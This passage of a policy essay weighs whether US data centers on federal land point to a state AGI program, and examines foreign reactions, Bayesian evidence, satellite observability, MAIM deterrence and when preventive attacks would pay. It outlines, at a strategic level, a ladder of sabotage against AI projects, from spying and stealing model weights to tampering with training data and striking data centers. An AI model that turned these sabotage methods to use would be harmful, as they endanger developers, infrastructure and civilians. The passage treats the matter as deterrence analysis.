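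The last row comes from EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which also found that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who thinks one side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

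Bessent described the November plans in a New York speech on November 10. The US and China would share methods of testing advanced models and warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". A fuller version of the report, on ChinaTechNews, adds that when Trump approved the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

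It is unclear whether the US-China AI dialogue met in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. The presidents' meeting may have replaced it, or the session may have been postponed. On November 23 the Brookings Institution held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about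 how the two countries were moving forward.

The main result was an agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent, who described it to CNBC the day after the summit. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he says both that humans are involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" starts without a human. The second version is much weaker, because an operation that a person has approved could still use AI to choose thousands of targets. Both versions go beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither restricts what either country builds.

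### What the dialogue shows about Beijing's fears

The agreed agenda covers accidents, misunderstandings and the human role in war. Neither government has reported an agreement to limit data centers, the size of training runs or AGI research. A government convinced that an American program was about to give the United States lasting superiority would probably want such limits, or at least inspections, because a warning that a model had misbehaved would help it little.

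The choice of officials suggests something similar. Diplomats and security staff ran the Geneva talks, whereas trade and finance officials have handled the new dialogue. Governments do not usually rely on trade and finance officials to deal with a feared weapons program. But the trade talks were also the busiest working channel between the two countries, so convenience may explain the choice.

China's chip purchases are more revealing, because they involve a trade-off. Washington lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under license. Bessent said that few orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chip industry. If China's government expected the contest over AGI to end within two or three years, it would presumably take every good chip on offer. Passing them up to protect its own chipmakers suggests that it is planning for a long competition. But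 Bessent has an interest in this account, since it makes American controls look well judged. Chinese companies can also rent foreign chips abroad, though the Commerce Department moved to restrict that three days before the summit.

The public record does not show what China's intelligence services report to Xi. A government that feared an American breakthrough might keep quiet to avoid showing weakness, or join a dialogue to learn what the Americans were doing. It could also use the incident channel to learn about some failures in American models. The public evidence therefore makes acute alarm less likely but does not rule it out.

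### China's own programs

If Chinese leaders think Genesis will give the United States an advantage, the obvious response is to build their own version. China does have programs that closely resemble it. The main ones came first:

| Date | Program | Resemblance to the American effort |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national network of eight computing hubs | Directs data centers to places with land and power |
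| March 2023 | A science ministry program for AI-driven research | Applies AI to problems in several sciences |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus", a State Council plan to spread AI through the economy | Calls for scientific models, shared datasets and upgraded research facilities |
| October 2025 | Communist Party proposals for the next five-year plan | Ask AI to lead a change in how scientists work |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | – |

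The AI Plus plan puts science first among its fields of application. Its scientific models, open datasets and AI-equipped research facilities match three of the six parts of the Genesis platform. The plan appeared three months before Trump signed the Genesis order, so Chinese officials cannot have been copying it. They may have been responding to American AI in general, and especially to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released four months before the science ministry's program.

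Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have looked to Genesis for lessons, and officials could use it to argue for bigger budgets later. Evidence that Genesis caused an increase would include an official document citing the American program, or a sudden change in plans soon after November 2025. It is unclear whether either exists. For now, the two governments seem to have reached similar ideas separately, since both have national laboratories, large scientific datasets and a belief that AI can speed up research.

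The Chinese programs also make it harder for Beijing to criticize American state direction of AI. Chinese officials could call Genesis a government takeover, but their own government directs AI in a similar way, deciding where computing hubs go and which sciences get AI funding.

### Russia

Russian state media have treated the American renaming as minor news. Sputnik's Chinese service reported the order on September 30 without warning of an American weapons program. RIA Novosti (2026), another state agency, relayed the Chinese foreign ministry's view that countries should seek consensus as the technology develops. Sputnik's more alarming headline about the Super Intelligence Force was probably a translator's mistake.

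President Vladimir Putin's best-known remark on AI long predates the American programs. In September 2017 he told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Western writers have quoted this ever since as evidence that Russia sees AI as a contest for total power. In the same talk, Putin also said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share what it developed.

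Putin's more recent statements concern dependence. In November 2025, five days before the Genesis order, he told a conference in Moscow that Russia needed its own large language models and called for a national task force to coordinate the work. Russia has far less computing power than the United States or China, so it has more reason than either to fear exclusion. It is unclear whether Russian officials have commented on Genesis or the federal sites. Putin was also in Shenzhen in November, when Xi was promoting international cooperation on AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*.

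### Japan, Europe and India

Japan joined Genesis in June 2026, building on an October 2025 technology agreement with the United States that covered AI, quantum computing and fusion. The White House had compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project, and Japan is the only country ever attacked with that project's bombs. Japanese leaders could hardly have explained their decision to voters if they had taken the comparison literally.

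Much of Genesis is shared science, so a partner can see the program that way. The program's official site, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, promises faster discovery and energy innovation and also lists stronger national security as an aim. Five of the first 26 challenges serve the American nuclear arsenal. Japan has a policy of neither possessing nor making nuclear weapons, and no public evidence suggests that it takes part in those five. Japanese scientists could work on fusion or materials while Americans with clearances used related tools on warheads. A method for testing new materials is useful for both kinds of work, and given Japan's policy, how well the platform separates them matters more for Japan than for most partners.

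Japan has also invested in the data centers and gas plants at Portsmouth. Anyone who sabotaged the site would damage an American ally's property as well as an American project, and would be accountable to both governments.

European governments have mostly responded to American AI by trying to depend on it less. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, the same number as Solstice, the largest Genesis machine. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared the plan to CERN, a physics laboratory that European states run together and that does no military research. Three weeks before Trump launched Genesis, the Commission also started a pilot called RAISE, which gives scientists computing power, data and funding for AI research. RAISE has €107 million, so it is at most a small counterpart to Genesis.

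European officials' choice of CERN over the Manhattan Project as a comparison shows something about how they want voters to see large AI programs, but not how they see the American one. An official European assessment of Genesis is hard to find. Their public worries about the United States are more about American cloud companies, which hold European data and could cut off service, than about an American AGI.

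At least some commentary in India adopts the mobilization reading. Samvada World's *The Genesis Mission*, a commentary from what appears to be an Indian site, calls the program a "strategic reorganisation of American scientific capability" and puts the Manhattan Project in its headline. It does not represent the view of the Indian government, which moved closer to the American effort in February 2026 by joining Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains. India also has its own program, the IndiaAI Mission of 2024, which has a budget of about $1.25 billion and gives startups and researchers cheap access to chips.

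Japan and India have both treated the American effort as something to join. Joining takes money and political capital, so their choices are stronger evidence than a foreign ministry's language. But allies would probably want to join even if they suspected a state AGI program, since they would gain more than anyone else from a place in it. Their choices show that they do not feel threatened, but not that the program is harmless to China.

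### Iran's attacks on data centers

Iran has already attacked American companies' data centers. Soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's facilities in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed direct hits on two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a nearby strike. Cloud services in the region failed, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

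The Iranian news agency Fars, which is close to the Revolutionary Guards, linked the Bahrain attack to such centers' support for enemy military and intelligence activity. At the end of March the Guards threatened a list of American technology companies, accusing them of helping to find people to assassinate. American forces did use AI in the war, but Iran published no evidence that the three damaged buildings were used for any of that work. Commercial data centers in the Gulf also serve banks, shops and delivery apps.

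Iran's stated reason was the data centers' role in a war already under way. Under the laws of war, an attacker may strike an object that makes an effective contribution to military action if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data center that helps select targets could meet this test, but one that only processes bank transfers could not. Iran's claim is about present use, which investigators could in principle check against contracts and computer records.

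A state would need a different argument to justify attacking a data center to prevent AGI. It would probably be at peace with the United States, and the data center might never have done any military work. The state would have to predict that a model trained there would become far more capable, that the American government would control it, and that Washington would then use it against the state. Fars made no such claim. The Gulf strikes show that a state that is already being bombed will hit commercial data centers with cheap drones, but they are not a precedent for attacking a data center because its owner hopes to develop AGI.

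The difference also changes which federal sites look most exposed. The Army plans to take its rent at Fort Bliss in computing power, so an enemy that used Iran's reasoning in a war could argue for striking the site even if the Army ran only logistics software there. Portsmouth has a tenant that wants to build AGI, but Iran's stated reason for its attacks would not apply there unless the tenant also did military work at the site.

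## Does federal siting show that Washington runs an AGI program?

Federal siting is weak evidence of a state AGI program, because the United States would probably lease land to data center developers whether or not it had such a program. Federal land offers space, access to power and faster permits, which appeal even to developers with no government customers. The siting should change foreign analysts' views only to the extent that a state program would make it more likely. If Washington would be about as likely to put data centers on federal land without a program, analysts can learn little from the siting, even though a site such as an old uranium plant may look alarming.

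### A worked example

This example uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Washington runs a state AGI program. The analyst also thinks a government would be 90% likely to use federal land for data centers if it had such a program, and 60% likely if it didn't.

Of 1,000 governments that fit this description, 100 would have a state program, and 90 of those would use federal land. Of the 900 without a program, 540 would also use federal land. In total, 630 governments would have data centers on federal land, and 90 of them, or about 14%, would have a program. News of the siting should therefore raise the analyst's belief that Washington runs a program from 10% to about 14%.

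The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, is easiest to use with odds. The analyst multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two chances:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the sign with a program ÷ chance without one)

Here the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. The new odds are 1 to 6, which is the same 14%.

Suppose the analyst learns instead that the government has taken custody of a frontier model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Perhaps only half of state programs would do this, since the rest might leave the weights with a contractor. But if 2% of governments without a program would do it, custody is 25 times as likely with a program as without one, and the analyst's belief that a program exists rises from 10% to about 74%. Custody is much stronger evidence than siting, even though fewer state programs would show it,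 because a government without a program would rarely have a reason to take the weights.

An analyst who finds federal siting strange will draw a different conclusion from the same leases:

| Sign | Chance with a state program | Chance without one | Belief after seeing it (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal siting, thought common | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Federal siting, thought unusual | 90% | 30% | 25% |
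| Federal siting, thought rare | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Government custody of weights | 50% | 2% | 74% |

Two analysts could agree on every fact about Portsmouth and still put the probability that Washington runs an AGI program at 14% and 50%, because they disagree about what American governments normally do with their land. It is hard to argue that federal siting would be rare without such a program, since American agencies have long leased public land for oil wells, grazing and solar farms, and both Biden and Trump offered it for data centers.

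The 90% may also be too high, because a government in a hurry might rent computers that companies have already installed on private land, which would save it years. If a state program were only 60% likely to use federal land, the analyst would learn nothing from the siting.

An analyst can also count the same evidence several times by treating related signs as independent. The federal land, its weapons history, the streamlined permits, the cabinet secretaries at the groundbreaking and the talk of a new Manhattan Project are connected. Once the Energy Department decides to lease land, much of what it can offer is at former weapons plants, its secretary will probably attend the ceremony, and the Manhattan Project comparison comes from the department's own history. Treating these as five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 10% belief to 46%.

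### What outsiders can and cannot observe

Foreign governments can find large data centers fairly easily. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to police international AI agreements, concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. One image classifier cited in the review detected every site above that size and missed all four below it. The Air Force wants projects of at least 100 megawatts, so its data centers would be easy to spot even if it had never advertised the land.

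A site's power supply gives a rough idea of how much computing it can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so the first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth could run about 600,000. Chip purchases can also be traced. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

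| Outsiders can observe | It tells them | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public leases and contracts | Who owns the buildings and what the government gets | Classified purchases |
| Satellite images | Size, cooling and progress of construction | What the computers are doing |
| Power supply | Roughly how many chips a site can run | Which training runs take place |
| Chip procurement | Who owns the hardware | Who sets the researchers' tasks and who holds the weights |

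The last column contains most of what would distinguish a state program from a lease. Closer measurement would help only partly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a data center's power draw may show whether it is developing AI or serving users. But power draw could look the same whether a company is training its next product or a government is training a secret model.

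A secret program could also run in a hidden data center, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden clusters equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But Solstice, the largest Genesis machine, is planned to be more powerful than any of these. A government that wanted the most computing power for a secret AGI project would therefore do better to hide the work inside a known data center than to hide the data center itself, and more satellite images of Portsmouth would not reveal that work.

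Better evidence of a state AGI program would come from outside the federal sites. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control. The government might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts and to take over the supply of computing power, leaving nobody else enough for a frontier training run. She recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models.

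A government-run AGI program would be difficult to hide completely. Chipmakers would have to tell commercial customers their orders were late, and rival AI companies would stop releasing new models. Congress might have to pass a law. Any of these would be much stronger evidence of such a program than a lease, because a government acting only as a landlord has little reason to cause them.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Silence is weaker evidence of a state program today because AI companies keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. If several of them suddenly withdrew from the market, that would be stronger evidence, although a company might also hold back a model because it was unsafe.

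In the worked example, custody of weights means that the government controls the model and decides who may use it. A copy on a classified network does not show this, because an ordinary customer can buy one. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that it had put its model Claude on a Top Secret system so that the nuclear weapons agency could test it for risks. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe mention this in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND. An analyst who mistook such a copy for custody would raise their estimate to 74% on evidence that should barely change it.

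The absence of reports that the government has taken custody of model weights is also only weak evidence against a state program. Suppose half of state programs took custody of weights, but outsiders found out only one time in ten. An analyst who put the chance of a state program at 10% and then heard nothing would lower it only to about 9.5%.

American analysts have the same problem with China. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, proposes a "watchboard" that would use lists of indicators and keywords to track Chinese work toward general AI through public sources.

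### The dispute over observability

These limits are the basis of a major criticism of MAIM, the theory of deterrence by sabotage that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. It requires states to distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary AI work, and to do so in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they can:

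- Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some of them across several sites, so there is a great deal to watch.
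- Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, and each side has reason to spread false information about its own progress.

Arnold worries that a state could lose its independence if it misses a real breakthrough, or start a needless conflict if it sees one that isn't there. In his example of a false alarm, the American government sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a dash to superintelligence. The Chinese government could make the same mistake about a commercial campus at an American uranium plant.

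In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. Without MAIM, they argue, states would have the same fears and no agreed way to manage them. They want governments to discuss what each would tolerate, negotiate inspections and respond to suspicious projects in steps. They also think a dangerous project would take months or years to succeed, leaving time to react.

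They are right that the fear would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But inspections that both sides accept are still mostly proposals. Until they exist, a government following MAIM would have to decide whether to commit sabotage based on the same poor evidence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think threats of sabotage can keep the peace only if states can see a great deal of each other's AI projects.

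Federal land has no special weight among MAIM's warning signs. Hendrycks and Khoja say that "AGI" is too vague to work as a threshold, and they would instead watch for "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A company could do that on private land and use a data center at a weapons plant only to answer customers' questions.

Remote siting can even look reassuring. The AI Safety Newsletter's summary of *Superintelligence Strategy* lists building data centers away from cities among the conditions for stable deterrence, because a rival could then strike them without killing many civilians. By that reasoning, a data center in the desert at Dugway would be a concession to China, because it would leave an American project exposed to attack. The Army has given no sign of thinking this way, but the same location can support opposite conclusions about the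 Army's intentions.

### Worst-case reasoning and the German bomb

A government might still treat the sites as a threat even though the evidence is so ambiguous. Political scientists would explain this with the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm and make the first state feel less safe too. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis to explain that uncertainty aggravates the dilemma, because states that cannot tell defensive steps from offensive ones assume the worst. She thinks AI is especially prone to this because nobody can count models and datasets the way spies counted missiles.

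The Army's plans could easily have this effect. An American officer might see an on-site power plant as protection against blackouts, while a Chinese officer might see a military AI center that will keep running in a war. If China built more military computing in response, the American officer would have a new reason to want the site.

Worst-case reasoning can be sensible, because the harm a mistake would do matters as well as its probability. A 14% chance of a hostile AGI program could justify spending more on intelligence. But officials who plan for a program may begin to talk as if they had found one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises on how Washington should respond to AGI, participants who thought it would give an advantage to whoever got it first recommended more aggressive action. The exercises are evidence about how people advising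 Washington might reason, not about how Chinese officials do.

The best-known overestimate of this kind comes from the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They had reasons, as HistoryNet recounts: German scientists had discovered fission, Germany had started uranium research early, and after Allied attacks it had quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful in some nuclear reactors.

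But Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that a German bomb program "was never started" and that German scientists were only studying what nuclear power could do. The German project cost an estimated 10 million marks, against $2 billion for the American one. They estimate that the electricity bill for a single plant at Oak Ridge was about as much as Germany spent on its entire wartime nuclear effort.

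Like federal siting, the German signs were ambiguous. A country would do early uranium research and want heavy water whether it meant to build a bomb or only a reactor. Enormous factories would have been better evidence of a bomb program. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using close to 1% of all the electricity generated in the United States, and Germany had nothing comparable.

The fear had some basis, though. Popp and his colleagues think Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by mid-1940. The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists tried harder than Popp's group believes, but he agrees that the Nazi state never made the necessary industrial effort.

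The mistake helped lead Allied commandos to sabotage the Norwegian plant and the United States to build the bomb. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American mission sent to investigate, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. This removed the original reason for the American program, but the program continued and its target shifted from Germany to Japan.

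Someone on the Allied side may have known much earlier. The conference abstract *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* discusses a claim that the British spy Paul Rosbaud reported Germany's decision to give up on an atomic bomb, though the evidence is thin. If he did, his report did not change the American effort.

Institutions can also filter out doubts. During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1961. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) reported that the US Army and Navy had disagreed with the higher estimates, but officials sidelined them.

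Governments have also underestimated rival programs, so analysts cannot correct for this by always assuming less. German intelligence seems to have missed the huge workforce at Oak Ridge. In September 1945 General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need about 10 years to make an atomic bomb, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, but it took less than four.

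### Disclosures that could separate the two cases

A disclosure is informative only if a government with a secret program would find it difficult to make. An official statement that the sites are commercial is uninformative, because a government hiding an AGI project would say the same thing. Publishing the leases is slightly more informative, but a government could put the instructions for a secret program in a separate contract.

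The Army could start by publishing how much computing power it will receive at Fort Bliss. It has to negotiate the amount anyway, and a 2% share would mean something very different from a 60% share. Congress could also require a yearly total for all government computing at the leased sites, including classified work, and have an independent inspector check it. A small total would be evidence against a state AGI program at those sites, since such a program would need a great deal of computing, though the total would not reveal what the computers did.

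Control of the models matters more. An auditor trusted by both countries could confirm that the tenant holds the weights and that no official can order, redirect or veto a training run. This would directly address whether Washington runs the program, and a false certificate would require the company, the government and the auditor to lie together. But such an audit is much harder to arrange, and neither government has offered anything similar.

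Military computing could also have its own building, network and power supply. Vaynman and Volpe recommend more generally that governments make military AI visibly different from civilian AI instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. If the two were separated at Fort Bliss, outsiders could estimate the size of the military part from its power use. If the Army combines commercial and military work on one campus, as it reportedly hopes to do, outsiders may have to treat the whole campus as military.

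Full inspections would reveal the most and face the most resistance. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses look alike and an inspector who could tell them apart would also learn valuable secrets. An inspector who examines a frontier model's code and training data might learn how to copy it or how to attack the forces that use it, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, adds that openness about a site can help a rival plan an attack on it.

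Even a true disclosure may fail to persuade. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat on the treaty that followed, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Mueller thinks foreign audiences will usually find some word or action that fits what they already suspect. In the American case, they could cite the president's comparison of the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project.

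A rival could also accept everything it was shown at Portsmouth and still suspect a secret project elsewhere. Or it could believe there is no secret project but worry about what Washington might do later. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let a president take effective control of frontier AI without formally nationalizing any company, although experts dispute how far those powers go. Even if OpenAI built AGI at Portsmouth under an entirely commercial lease, Chinese officials would have to consider how long it would stay in private hands.

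## Would a state AGI program justify preventive pressure?

A rival that believed Washington was running a state AGI program would have good reason to spy on it and some reason to interfere with it secretly. Bombing it would probably leave the rival worse off and would almost certainly be illegal. Whether a government would be tempted to attack, whether it would benefit, and whether the attack would be lawful or right are separate questions. The main published arguments about how China would react come from American and European authors, who predict Chinese behavior from general theories about states. Chinese scholars who have written about the American program mostly advise investment and diplomacy.

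### The commitment problem

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight. War destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

Suppose two states have 100 units of wealth to divide this year and another 100 next year. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but only a 20% chance next year. A war costs each side 10 units, and the winner takes everything from then on. Fighting now is worth 150 to the declining state (80% of 200, minus 10). If it waits, the rising state could hand over all 100 units this year, but would concede at most 30 next year, because it could expect 70 from fighting (80% of 100, minus 10). Peace is worth at most 130 to the declining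 state, less than war, so it attacks.

Both sides would do better than this if they divided the 200 units so that the rising state got 45 and the other state got 155. But the rising state would have to hand over 55 of those 155 next year, when it would no longer have any reason to.

A country that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be in the rising state's position. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that Washington could bind itself beforehand, since pressure from other countries would stop working once it had such an advantage. Delaney considers an unusual remedy in which developers write into the AI's rules that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build an AI without that safeguard. Chinese officials would still have to check that the rule was in the model, and Washington might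 not want to be constrained.

The declining state in the worked example attacked because it was much stronger at the time, and the logic is weak without that advantage. If its chance of winning now were 50%, fighting would be worth only 90, and the rising state could easily offer it more than that to keep the peace. China would only have to wreck a project, which is easier than winning a war, but it has no military superiority to protect it from American retaliation.

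### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built MAIM, their theory of deterrence by sabotage, on this kind of fear. Their paper sets out a ladder of measures:

- espionage against developers' messages, personal devices and buildings;
- covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, tampering with training data or making chips fail more often;
- open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them;
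- physical attacks on the same targets;
- wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because hackers could sabotage a training run without being noticed. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a developer might not realize that a disappointing model was the result of an attack.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also warns Washington against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. In its scenario, top researchers work in a "desert compound" and the government uses the Defense Production Act to send them chips. Satellites would easily find the compound, and rivals could attack it. The Army's published plans for its desert sites at Fort Bliss and Dugway don't include gathering researchers or requisitioning chips.

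People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk a limited attack to stop it, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand the technology, but then one of the assumptions behind racing would be false. It could try to keep the project secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is impossible at that scale. Or the rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, in which case an American victory would be far from assured.

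(Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive. It would be preventive in the sense used here, since the superintelligence would not exist yet.)

They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. That is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Inspections could solve a trust dilemma. But they expect inspection to be easy, because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Portsmouth is a counterexample, since OpenAI could train its most advanced models and serve ordinary ChatGPT users on the same campus.

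Americans who think superintelligence would be decisive cannot consistently expect China not to react, but this does not show that Chinese leaders think it would be decisive. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but might never matter as much there as in Silicon Valley. Both are American readings of China. A government that doubts AGI will arrive, or will be decisive, has little reason to risk a war over it.

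### When would an attack pay?

A simple model shows how sure a frightened government would need to be. It has four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the American program is real and would succeed.
- *s* is the chance that an attack would stop it.
- *L* is the rival's loss if the program succeeds.
- *c* is the cost of attacking.

*L* and *c* are fractions of everything the government values, so an *L* of 0.4 means it would lose 40% of that. The numbers used here are hypothetical.

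If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *q* × *L*. If it attacks, the program still survives with probability 1 − *s*, so the expected loss is *q* × (1 − *s*) × *L*, plus the cost *c*. Attacking is better only when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*

or, in other words, when *q* is greater than *c* ÷ (*s* × *L*). With *L* at 0.4, the results are:

| Chance that the attack works (*s*) | Cost of attacking (*c*) | Attack pays only if *q* exceeds |
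|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 150%, so never |

Most of *c* is the risk of retaliation. A 30% chance of a nuclear war that destroyed nearly everything the government valued would alone add about 0.3 to *c*. Delaney points out that the United States could not tell whether one of China's long-range missiles carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American officials would have to decide how to respond before it landed.

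The attacker also incurs *c* if it mistakes a commercial tenant for a state program, and the attack might persuade Congress to fund the kind of program the attacker feared. Similarly, after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons work and moved it into secret facilities.

Federal siting may raise both *q* and *c*. In the earlier probability example, news of the siting raised an analyst's belief in a state AGI program from 10% to 14%. If such a program has an even chance of succeeding, *q* rises from 5% to 7%. With *L* at 0.4 and an attack certain to work, the increase in *q* raises the value of attacking by only 0.008. If the siting raises *c* by more than 0.008, the rival has less reason to attack than before.

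The siting could easily add more than that for covert sabotage. Washington might treat damage to a private data center as a crime against a company, but damage to a data center at Fort Bliss would be an attack on an Army base. The siting matters less for missiles, because the United States would treat any missile strike on its soil as an attack on the country. For an analyst who thought federal siting was rare, belief rose to 50%, which makes *q* 25%. That puts an attack right at the lowest threshold in the table, provided that the siting added nothing to the attacker's losses.

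Even then, the attack would have to be certain to work. Destroying Portsmouth would delay one company, which also plans to use other campuses, and would leave its American competitors untouched. If *s* were only 5%, the threshold would be 500% even at the lower cost, so even certainty about the program would not justify the attack.

Measures with smaller downsides are worthwhile at much lower values of *q*. Suppose that espionage would prevent only 30% of the expected loss but had a downside of just 0.005. It would be worthwhile once *q* passed about 4%, so a government with a *q* of 7% should spy but not bomb. Successful spying also weakens the case for a later attack. If a stolen model kept the rival close enough to reduce *L* from 0.4 to 0.1, an attack with a downside of 0.1 would never be worthwhile, even if it were certain to succeed.

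Influence campaigns are also cheap. OpenAI has reported that operators working for Beijing covertly spread messages to manipulate the American debate about AI, according to FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026). FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, considers data centers an inviting subject for such campaigns. OpenAI has a commercial interest in treating opposition to data centers as foreign interference, but its report could still be right. If it is, Beijing could have ordinary competitive reasons for wanting fewer American data centers.

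War changes the calculation because a government already fighting the United States has taken on most of the risk. If *c* fell to 0.01, an attack that was certain to work would be worthwhile at a *q* of 2.5%. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the largest AI campuses to become high-value targets in future wars. In a war over Taiwan, China might well consider attacking data centers it would have left alone in peacetime, whoever owned the land.

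### How likely is an attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways AGI could lead to preventive war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Both findings also appear in the abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

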